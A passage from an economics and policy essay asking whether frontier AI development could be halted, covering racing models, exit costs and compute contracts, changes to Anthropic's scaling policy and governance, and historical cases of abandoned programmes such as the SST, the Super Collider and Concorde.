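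Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer one more month would have to make the labs before they would accept the delay. Under a common rule, it has to lower the total hazard by only 0.25 per cent, enough to make up for receiving the payoff a month later. For a racing lab, the requirement is

Nr + κ(N − 1)s

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and s is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, this comes to 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 per cent, or 33 times as much.

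The difference arises partly because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and partly because the labs are competing for the prize. Removing the contest alone, so that speed no longer affected who wins, would lower the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove. But if each lab already had to count all the danger it added, removing the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the improvement. Neither cause has a fixed share because each strengthens the other.

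One lab can do little alone to reduce the chance of catastrophe. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of compute they use for research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to every lab.

The numbers come from a scenario that Gan based partly on judgments by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chose the strength of the contest to match. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but doesn't prove that it is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest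 can explain the assumed speed.

Gan's result still matters for the argument from revenue because it shows that a distant prize can keep a race going as long as customers or investors fund the competitors.

### Why the models disagree

The four models differ most in what a rival does when one developer holds back.

| Model | What a developer gets by holding back | What its rival does | Effect of greater danger |
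|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to Ruin* | Income from its existing technology | Stops too, once the danger is high enough and it sees the other stop | Both stop sooner |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Slower growth but less danger | Slows too, or races, depending on what each expects | Pacing becomes easier to maintain |
| Tan | Almost nothing | Deploys | No effect on the choice to deploy |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | A smaller chance of the prize | Slows only part of the way | Each lab slows, but counts only its share of the danger |

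Tan's model is pessimistic because it assumes both that only one side can win the prize and that the rival is certain to go ahead. If AI companies can share a market for years, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now, second place is worth a good deal and the model overstates the pressure to hurry. The model fits better if the first company to build AGI could permanently dominate everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* is optimistic largely because it assumes that each firm can see the other stop and that neither can start again. But AI companies keep much of their research secret and can restart a training run whenever they like.

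Across these models, early revenue can also either encourage or discourage stopping. A company with customers has income that it could lose in a disaster and could live on if it stopped, which favours restraint. But if that income falls whenever a rival gets ahead, the company has a reason to keep up. In Gan's model, labs earn nothing from customers, and only the contest for the final prize keeps them in the race.

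Fudenberg and Koh leave out the cost of development, which makes continuing look too attractive. If development costs c a year, a firm whose rival has stopped should continue only if its profit growth exceeds λ + rc/π. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $43 billion a year on research (c) and would have earned about $41 billion a year without that spending if sales had held steady (π). At an interest rate (r) of 10 per cent, the cost of research would raise the growth it needs by about 11 percentage points. Once this cost is included, the level of profit matters too, because the same research spending raises the required growth by less when profit is higher.

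None of the four models includes a funder that can refuse to pay, so they cannot show whether investors could end a race that the companies would continue, as investors might at OpenAI.

The models also assume that all developers agree about the danger. In the pacing example, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.05 a year and the other believes it is 0.20. The sceptical firm prefers racing to pacing together. The worried firm would rather pace together, but if it expects its rival to race regardless, it does best to race too. A firm that doubts the danger can therefore keep a more cautious one in the race, unless the cautious firm believes the hazard is above 0.25 a year.

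## Long contracts, exit costs and the difficulty of abandoning a project

In the models of competition in the last section, a company can stop for free. In practice, a company that closes a line of work may have to pay off staff and break contracts, and it has to pay again if it restarts the work. Dixit (1989) showed in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* that such costs can keep a firm in a business at prices too low for it to have entered.

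Suppose a firm can run a business for 100 a year. Entering costs 500, leaving costs 300, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If income will never change, the firm should enter only if its income will exceed 150 a year, which covers the running cost and 50 in interest on the entry cost. Once the firm has entered, the 500 is sunk. Leaving would cost 300, equivalent to 30 a year, so the firm should accept losses of up to 30 a year and leave only if its income falls below 70.

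Between 70 and 150, a firm already in the business should stay and a firm outside should keep out. Economists call this *hysteresis*. Uncertainty widens the gap, as these results from Dixit's model show for income that fluctuates without any trend:

| Yearly volatility of income | Enter above | Leave below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 70 |
| 10% | 187 | 56 |
| 20% | 230 | 46 |

A firm outside the market waits longer to enter because income may fall just after it has paid the entry cost of 500. A firm already in the market puts up with bigger losses before leaving because income may recover, and coming back would cost another 500.

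A frontier developer that would find it expensive to rebuild its research teams has a similar reason to keep them working through a bad spell. But the same costs would help to keep a halt in place. At a volatility of 20 per cent, a firm whose income dropped to 40 would leave and would not return when income recovered to 100, or even to 200. A developer that had disbanded its teams would therefore need a much better reason to restart than it would have needed to carry on. This effect would be weak in a short pause, because the researchers would still be on the payroll.

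### Chips the company pays for either way

Anthropic rents most of its compute, and its contracts run to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of its power and data centre deals last 20 years and include "take-or-pay" terms. These terms require a customer to pay for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it.

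These payments make stopping less attractive because it saves less. In the example without uncertainty, suppose 60 of the 100 in running costs is for chips under a take-or-pay contract. Stopping would then save only 40 a year, and the firm should continue until its income falls below 10 instead of 70.

That assumes the chips would otherwise stand idle. Suppose instead that a company owes 80 this year for a set of chips that would be worth 60 in research and 50 serving customers, after all other costs. It should continue its research, because it would lose 20 that way, compared with 30 by serving customers and 80 by switching the chips off. If serving customers were worth 70, the company should stop the research and lose only 10. Because the company owes the 80 whatever it does, a take-or-pay contract removes the cost of the chips from the decision to continue, but it does not by itself favour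 research over other uses.

How hard it is for a company to abandon frontier AI development depends on whether it can switch its research chips to serving customers. Li, James and colleagues (2007) explain in *Real Options* that the option to abandon a project is worth more if the firm can resell its assets or put them to another use.

The share prospectus that describes Anthropic's compute as a single pool also warns that some of it may not suit the company's future needs. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has spent years building software that assigns work to different cloud providers and to four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This software should make switching easier.

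However, Gan suggests that compute built for training may be poorly suited to other work once training ends. He leaves the question open and models two extreme cases, one in which customers can use all the freed compute at once and one in which they can use none of it.

Even if every chip could serve customers, the last ones switched over would be worth less than the first. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so giving them all the compute would nearly quadruple their share. Anthropic would probably have to cut its prices to sell that much. If use rose only slightly faster than prices fell, as Demirer and colleagues found in the short run, the extra capacity would bring in little extra revenue. Anthropic might therefore gain by moving some chips from research to customers but lose by moving all of them.

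Anthropic can also leave some contracts early. Its May 2026 deal with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Anthropic would owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period, compared with up to $45 billion for the full term. Later deals between the two companies may have different terms.

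Anthropic's strategy for its own data centres is to secure the buildings early and delay the larger spending on chips, so that it can reconsider before committing to the most expensive part. Its leases on Broadcom equipment last only five years, so it will face the same choice several times during a 20-year power contract.

### When a company may not be able to pay

Fixed payments can favour research in another way if a company is in danger of bankruptcy. Suppose a company owes 100 and can repay it only from future earnings. If it stops research and serves customers, it will earn 90. If it builds a new model, it has an equal chance of earning 150 or 10.

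| | Average earnings | Average left for owners | Average paid to creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop research | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Build the new model | 80 | 25 | 55 |

The new model is the worse investment, but the owners prefer it because they keep the profit if it succeeds and the creditors bear most of the loss if it fails. The creditors would therefore prefer the company to stop.

Anthropic is far from this position, with well over $200 billion in cash, investments and credit after its share sale. But Kahn reports that the company told investors it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth to slow. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, institutional investors lend money for data centres and chips on the strength of Anthropic's promised payments, and Google and Broadcom back some of the risk. These lenders and backers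 would bear part of the loss if Anthropic did not pay. The lenders need Anthropic to pay its bills whether it uses the chips for research or to serve customers.

### Why firms fail to stop

Firms often continue projects that they could abandon cheaply. Adner and Levinthal argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that paying for a project in stages gives a firm no flexibility unless it is prepared to stop. The three-stage programme with a prize of 160, for example, was worth starting only for backers who would stop after a failure.

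Unlike the owner of a share option, the manager of a research project has no market price to consult and no fixed date for deciding, and can influence the outcome by changing the project. Adner and Levinthal also point out that nobody can prove a project has failed. If researchers miss a target, they have shown only that they could not reach it with the time and money they had. A product that customers reject may still appeal to buyers in another market. Managers can therefore always propose a new goal, and the decision to stop becomes a negotiation between them and the executives who control the budget.

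Their remedy is to fix the project's goals, deadline and stopping criteria in advance. Research often leads to useful discoveries that nobody planned, though, and a firm that sticks to its criteria will miss some of them.

Frontier AI is an extreme case of a project whose goals can change. A model that disappoints people who hoped for AGI may still sell well as a programming tool, and one that programmers dislike may suit lawyers or scientists. Investors therefore struggle to say what result would count as failure.

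McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied in the same journal in 2004 with a broader definition, under which an investment is a real option if it gives the firm the right to make a decision later. Li and colleagues adopt this definition in their review. The two sides disagree partly over what the term means. A firm that never uses its right to stop still has that right but doesn't benefit from it.

Experiments support the worry that people will not abandon a failing project. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial head of a company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen. They then read how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division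 about $13 million on average, compared with $8 million to $9.5 million in the other groups. Psychologists call this tendency *escalation of commitment*. However, the students had no real money at stake and no boss to overrule them.

Guler (2007), in *Throwing Good Money after Bad?*, found that American venture capital firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds of funding, even when its prospects were getting worse. A project near completion has fewer stages left to pay for, which could justify some of this persistence but would not explain why the firms held on as expected returns fell.

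Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested ways to make managers drop a failing product. Giving them better information did little, but committing to a decision rule beforehand helped, and so did bringing in a new person to decide.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some AI companies have written stopping criteria of this kind into their safety policies. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling, delay new models, or both, whenever its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. The promise covered gains from better algorithms as well as from larger training runs. In comments on a British government proposal, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

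Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. It met the second condition if it succeeded on half of a list of test tasks. Anthropic would test its models every three months and each time the effective computing power used to train them grew fourfold. If a model set off a warning before the required protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had put them in place or shown that the test was too strict.

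Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause frontier scaling, and to keep existing models available to its partners during a pause.

But Anthropic wrote the tests and judged the results. It could also change the rules if its board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

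Anthropic changed some of the criteria in October 2024. Signs that a model could copy itself and survive would no longer trigger stricter protections automatically, but would lead to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer believed these abilities, at the level it had first set, required ASL-3 protections. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was safely below the danger threshold, and added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

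A critic could accuse Anthropic of moving the goalposts by revising its criteria, while Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious. Both positions are understandable given Adner and Levinthal's trade-off. Anthropic set its criteria before it knew much about the models they would apply to, so it had reason to revise them as it learned more, but a company with that freedom can also change its criteria when they become inconvenient.

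The central promise remained after these changes. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according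 to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new policy still contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- *If Anthropic is ahead:* it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
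- *If all its competitors are careful:* it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument.

Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival. Both promises also depend on what Anthropic believes about companies that keep much of their research secret, so outsiders would find it hard to enforce either one. Under the original policy, an outsider could at least ask whether a model had passed a test.

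Anthropic did add other checks. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, according to its list of versions.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some went further and said that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Mowshowitz thought newspaper reports that blamed competitive pressure were oversimplified but not wrong.

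Anthropic's argument is a version of the claim that no developer gains by stopping alone, but it is about safety rather than profit. It is plausible if the developer that pauses is much more careful than the others. But in Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. The argument also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and made the promise anyway. The main change by 2026 was that the models were closer to the point at which keeping the promise could be expensive.

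Even without a binding promise, a company can choose to pause, and Anthropic did delay a training run in late 2026. But a firm that decides case by case faces the problem Adner and Levinthal warn about, that the people running the project can always find a reason to continue.

### What public shareholders can change

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and opened 34 per cent above their sale price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The new shareholders have few formal ways to stop the company or keep it going. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote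 them. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The law does not require the directors to choose the most profitable course either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, holders of as little as $2 million in shares of a listed public benefit corporation can sue if they think the directors have failed to strike this balance. But the courts give wide discretion to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision.

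Shareholders will have more influence through the share price. Investors are paying for growth, so the shares would probably fall sharply within minutes if the directors announced a halt. Employees who own shares would lose money, and Anthropic would pay more to raise funds. Before the listing, directors considering a halt did not face this kind of public reaction.

The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers five possible checks on Anthropic's next training run: the company's own policy, its customers, its compute suppliers, its public shareholders and the trust. It concludes that none of them is currently set up to stop the run. That seems too strong for the trust, which can replace most of the directors. But the trustees might not use that power to stop a training run, and Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

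## Large programmes abandoned before they paid

Premise 1 of the argument from revenue is that abandoned research programmes promised a return only at the end. The history of four American programmes and one Japanese programme provides a test of this claim.

### An airliner, an atomic aircraft and a particle collider

In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop an airliner that could fly faster than sound, the Supersonic Transport (SST). Britain and France were already working on one, Concorde. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, recounts that the US government took the European effort more seriously after Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes.

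The federal government paid most of the SST's development costs, and Congress had to approve the money. By March 1971 the project had cost $860 million, and settling the remaining contracts would bring the total to about $1.1 billion, according to *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper article from that month. No American supersonic airliner had flown. Airlines had placed orders, but Boeing could not earn much from them until it delivered the aircraft.

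Congress cut off the money that month, even though President Nixon had lobbied hard against the cut. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that Nixon wrote to Senator Margaret Chase Smith, who was undecided, that he was saving a naval shipyard on her state's border, and that she showed the letter to reporters. Senator Clinton Anderson had previously supported the aircraft but voted against it because, he said, his mail was heavily opposed.

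Supporters tried again in May, asking for $83.5 million to continue building two prototypes. They made a sunk-cost argument that it would be foolish to stop after spending $1 billion. The Senate refused by 58 votes to 39, according to HistoryNet, although 26 airlines still had orders for 122 aircraft. Environmental groups had campaigned against sonic booms, but the senators mostly debated whether the airliner made economic sense.

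The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission began work on a nuclear-powered military aircraft in 1946, hoping it could stay in the air far longer than any that burned fuel. By June 1961, three months after the programme ended, it had cost $1.04 billion, according to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an audit for Congress. The Air Force and the commission each paid about half, and the Navy added $14 million. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but they had not built a prototype of the aircraft, and the programme had earned nothing.

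Kennedy told Congress that a militarily useful nuclear-powered aircraft was still a very remote prospect. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that he expected the first experimental flight alone to cost at least another $1 billion. But General Electric, one of the main contractors, concluded in its own review that the programme ended mainly because the military had no requirement for such an aircraft.

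The audit helps explain why the programme took 15 years to stop. Its aims alternated between research and a rush to build a weapon, so nobody had a fixed target by which to declare it a failure. Temporary groups reviewed the work often, but they relied on short visits and briefings, and few members served on more than one group. The Defense Department once took more than two years to make a decision the commission needed.

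The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant machine in Texas for smashing particles together, had a clearer goal, but the Department of Energy's estimate of its cost rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993), testimony by the same audit office. By October 1993 the department expected a total of just under $11 billion, of which Congress and the state of Texas had spent more than $2 billion. That month the House of Representatives voted 282 to 143 to end the project, according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993).

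*Looking Back* (American Institute of Physics, 1993) attributes the collider's cancellation to its cost, pressure to cut the budget deficit, poor bookkeeping and a lack of foreign money. Hardly anyone in Congress attacked the science. Many new members had won their seats by promising to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed the collider. The same Congress kept funding the space station, which had many of the same problems but supported far more jobs, spread over more of the country.

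Stopping was expensive in the short run. Congress put the $640 million that the Clinton administration had wanted for another year of building the Super Collider towards closing it instead, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993). Closing the contracts for the supersonic transport (SST) was expected to cost about $240 million, nearly three times what its supporters wanted for the next step. Congress cancelled both programmes anyway, probably because it expected to save much more in later years.

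### Synthetic fuels and the value of stopping

After the oil crises of the 1970s, the US government wanted to make liquid fuel and gas from coal and shale. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied Roberts and Weitzman's stopping rule to liquid fuel from coal, using data from mid-1980. They assumed the government would pay $10 billion in subsidies, enough for three to five full-size plants using different processes. If the results were good, an industry producing a million barrels a day would follow ten years after the start.

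They expected the fuel to cost $44 a barrel, $14 more than oil at $30. Building the plants would resolve cost uncertainty with a standard deviation of $10 a barrel. At their interest rate of 5 per cent, the whole subsidy equalled about $2.50 on every barrel the industry would later produce. A government that had to commit all the money at the outset should therefore have gone ahead only if it expected the new fuel to cost at least $2.50 a barrel less than oil, but one that could stop at any time should have gone ahead if it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above oil.

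The estimated premium of $14 was too high to pass even the second test, but a modest rise in the price of oil would have changed that. If only the cost of the coal used as raw material ($12 of the $44) rose with the price of oil, starting made sense as long as oil prices grew by more than 1.5 per cent a year after inflation. If half the $44 rose with oil, oil prices had to grow by more than 3.2 per cent a year.

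Weitzman and colleagues concluded that the government should start the programme but drop it if results were bad or if its expectations failed to improve for some time. They recommended starting although, by their figures, the new fuel had only about a 14 per cent chance of turning out cheaper than oil, even with a premium of $11. They also noticed that estimates of the fuel's cost had stayed just above the price of oil for more than 25 years, and had jumped when that price did.

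In 1980 Congress chose a synthetic fuels programme with production targets. It created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and authorised $20 billion in loans, guarantees and other incentives for private companies. The corporation was meant to operate until at least 1992, but the programme ended in 1986. The National Academies' *Government Support for Civilian Technology* attributes this to a steep fall in energy prices, worries about the environment, the Reagan administration's lack of enthusiasm and poor management. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes such subsidies, says in *New Technology Policy* that the programme wasted $3 billion.

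Companies had shown that they could build and run large synthetic fuel plants to specification, so technical failure does not explain why the programme ended. A plant could also earn revenue from its first barrel, before the rest of the industry existed. But sales at the market price might not cover its costs, so the government offered price guarantees. Income that depends on such guarantees gives the funder no reason to continue. When oil became cheap, each barrel needed a larger subsidy.

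### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer for AI, one that would draw logical conclusions using many processors at once. The ministry spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) over about a decade. Researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted special ones, and MITI eventually gave the software away.

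The project reached its planned end in 1992, so it was not really cancelled, and no further money was needed to finish it. It had a short follow-up and left MITI free to fund a different computing programme. A ministry that sets an end date can stop by declining to fund another project. It does not have to prove that the first one failed, which was the difficulty Adner and Levinthal saw in stopping research.

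The American military research agency DARPA had its own ten-year programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, to build "machines that think". It dropped the programme in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing. Neither government stopped because it thought AI was too dangerous.

### Programmes that went on without income

The abandoned programmes mostly fit Premise 1, but showing that a lack of income ended them would also require looking at programmes that earned nothing and continued.

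In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied six American programmes: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Cohen later told Michaud in an interview (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*) that only the satellites had been worth their cost. She criticised the government for failing to change course on four of the six after learning that they would probably not work. She did not count a programme as a failure just because it produced nothing to sell.

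Her clearest example is the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, a demonstration plant for reactors that make more nuclear fuel than they use. In the 1960s planners expected electricity demand to grow fast, uranium to run short and ordinary reactors to boom. By 1975 all three expectations had proved wrong, but the government kept trying to build the plant for another eight years. As the estimated cost rose, the government cut other breeder reactor research to pay for the plant.

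Contractors across the country had work from Clinch River, so their representatives in Congress had reason to protect it. According to The American Prospect, Cohen and Noll argue that this pressure is greatest once a project is running, because cancelling it destroys jobs that people already have. Questions about costs and benefits carry most weight before the project starts. A programme can therefore become politically harder to stop even as it becomes a worse investment.

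According to the magazine, local jobs sway votes least when projects are very small or very large. A very large project attracts national attention, so members vote by party and principle. This pattern fits the collider but not the space station, which was even larger and survived partly because of its jobs. Cohen told Michaud that researchers know small projects are easily cut, so they protect themselves by making a project too big to cancel.

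Concorde is the most useful comparison because its backers tried to build much the same product as the SST at the same time. In 1959 a British committee estimated that developing the larger version would cost $210 million to $270 million, and warned that other countries might capture the market if Britain waited. Development eventually cost Britain and France more than £1 billion, roughly ten times the estimate. Concorde carried no paying passengers until 1976, and even then the governments had to subsidise it heavily. The manufacturers built only 20, six of which never carried passengers, and airlines paid far below the list price for some of the rest, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*.

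Concorde survived largely because the treaty that Britain and France signed in 1962 gave neither country a right to withdraw. A new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, but carried on because it feared that France would take it to the International Court of Justice and win damages. National prestige and jobs in the aircraft industry also helped, but the American SST had those advantages too. Stopping Concorde required both governments to change their minds together, while a majority in one chamber of Congress was enough to stop the SST.

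The Europeans may also have continued with Concorde because they had less left to pay for. Concorde first flew in 1969, while Boeing had not finished a prototype by 1971. Under the stopping rule, a lower remaining cost is a good reason to continue, but it cannot explain why Britain carried on in 1964, before anyone had built a Concorde.

### What drug companies do with their own money

All these programmes depended on governments, and politicians may abandon research because they lose interest or lose elections. But drug development suggests that private backers are no more patient.

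A drug company usually spends many years on a new drug before it can sell it. Most projects fail on the way. The trade association BIO calculated these success rates for the years 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 520 |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 87 |
| Review by the regulator | 90.6% | 79 |

Drug companies most often abandon a drug after Phase II, just before Phase III, the most expensive stage. Of the drugs that enter Phase II, 71 per cent go no further, so the average Phase II trial saves a large company about $61 million in Phase III costs, based on Guedj and Scharfstein's cost figures.

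A privately funded programme can still be stopped if its backers get clear results before each large payment. A drug trial provides such results because it has a fixed question, a fixed number of patients and a regulator who will reject weak evidence. The SST and nuclear aircraft programmes had no comparable test.

Drug development shows that private companies readily abandon projects, but a company that gives up on one drug moves its money to others, and the industry continues. Similarly, an AI developer that cancelled a disappointing model and started on another would not have halted AI development. The drug industry therefore provides little evidence about whether companies would abandon a whole field.

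### The programmes that people forget

Famous cases make up a small part of the record of abandoned programmes. States have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee refused to fund OGAS, a planned national computer network.

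People remember the weapons that armies used and the arms treaties that failed better than the weapons that nobody built, so anyone who judges from memory will underestimate how often governments have held back. Even a historian who finds such a case may assume that the technology could never have worked, and overlook a decision that somebody made for other reasons, such as fear of the risks, a treaty or a quarrel between ministries.

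There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a list of abandoned programmes leaves out similar ones that continued. Its length therefore doesn't show how likely a given programme is to stop. An idea that its inventor never took beyond a sketch was also much easier to give up than a project with thousands of employees.

Companies' decisions are even less well documented. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used published sources, a database of incidents and a survey of practitioners to study why organisations decide against building AI systems or abandon them. They grouped the reasons into ethical concerns, objections from the people affected, technical difficulties, changes inside the organisation, lack of resources, and legal worries. Organisations often had reasons unrelated to ethics. But most of the decisions were about a particular system, which an organisation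 can drop without affecting frontier scaling.

### Separating lack of income from other causes

Besides lacking income, these programmes usually had other weaknesses, any of which might have ended them. The last column of this table lists what the backers could use if they stopped.

| Programme | Outcome | Who could end it alone | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Cancelled | Either chamber of Congress | Slower airliners |
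| Nuclear aircraft | Cancelled | The president, by ending his support | Ordinary bombers and missiles |
| Super Collider | Cancelled | Either chamber of Congress | Smaller colliders |
| Synthetic fuels | Cancelled | Congress | Oil |
| Fifth Generation | Ended on schedule | MITI | Ordinary computers |
| Clinch River | Cancelled years late | Either chamber of Congress | Ordinary reactors |
| Concorde | Completed | Neither government | Slower airliners |

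Public funding cannot fully explain why these programmes were stopped. Drug companies stop most of their projects even though the money is private, and governments kept funding Concorde and Clinch River for years. Governments may even be slower than companies to stop a project, because the people who decide are spending taxpayers' money and may gain votes from the jobs it creates.

Technical failure was a good reason to end the nuclear aircraft, but the synthetic fuel plants worked, and members of Congress who voted against the collider called it good science. The more common problem was that the result would cost more than it was worth to the people paying for it.

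Both American programmes still had rivals when Congress cancelled them, so the loss of a rival does not explain the decisions. Concorde had already flown when Congress cancelled the SST, and Britain and France kept building Concorde afterwards. When Congress cancelled the collider, European physicists were planning their own, the Large Hadron Collider, which gained more from the decision than any other project, according to APS's *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC*. Rivalry did help to start the SST, and to keep it going through the late 1960s when other arguments for it had failed, so it made stopping harder but not impossible.

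Low military value could explain why the collider and the nuclear aircraft were abandoned. The collider was not expected to benefit national security directly, and the aircraft had little military value, at least by General Electric's account. But most states that considered building nuclear weapons also gave up, even though few things have more military value. Some of them could rely on an ally's weapons, but relying on an ally's AI would have little appeal to a country that thought AI would decide a war.

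*Control by one decision-maker* has better support, mainly from the contrast between Concorde and the SST. It is not enough by itself, because the decision-maker must also want to stop the programme. Congress, for example, could have ended Clinch River in 1975 but did not.

Lack of income probably mattered chiefly because it let outsiders end a programme whenever it needed more money. Communications satellites are a partial test of this, since they were the only one of Cohen's six programmes that paid for itself many times over. Once companies could earn a profit from satellites, Congress could no longer have ended the industry just by withholding research money. One case cannot settle whether revenue makes a technology impossible to stop, but this one fits that argument better than any of the abandoned programmes does.

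Premise 1 is therefore roughly true as a description, though synthetic fuels and the Fifth Generation fit it imperfectly. It is weaker as an explanation, because a lack of income made stopping possible but did not cause it.

### Conditions under which backers stopped

These conditions recur in the abandonments, although few of the programmes met all of them:

1. The programme needed new money at short intervals, and somebody outside it decided whether to pay.
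2. One government, legislature or company could end the work without anyone else's consent.
3. The expected cost had risen, or the expected benefit had fallen, by enough for outsiders to see.
4. Any sales would have fallen short of the cost of carrying on.
5. The backers could meet most of their needs in some other way.
6. The people who would lose jobs or contracts lacked the votes or influence to prevent it.

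OpenAI, which still depends on investors, meets the first of these conditions, but Anthropic largely does not. No single government can end frontier scaling everywhere, because developers work in more than one country. But if frontier scaling stopped, customers could keep using existing models, just as passengers could fly on existing, slower aircraft instead of Concorde.

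## Profitable technologies that were halted

Premise 5 of the argument from revenue is that nobody outside the AI companies can end their work. Governments have ended several activities that were still earning money, although most took about twenty years to end.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the largest producer, the American company DuPont, had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

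DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed that they posed a significant threat, but it also warned that industries linked to them employed more than 200,000 Americans. Johnson Wax, one of its customers, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out most aerosol uses. The drop in demand left American producers with spare capacity, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

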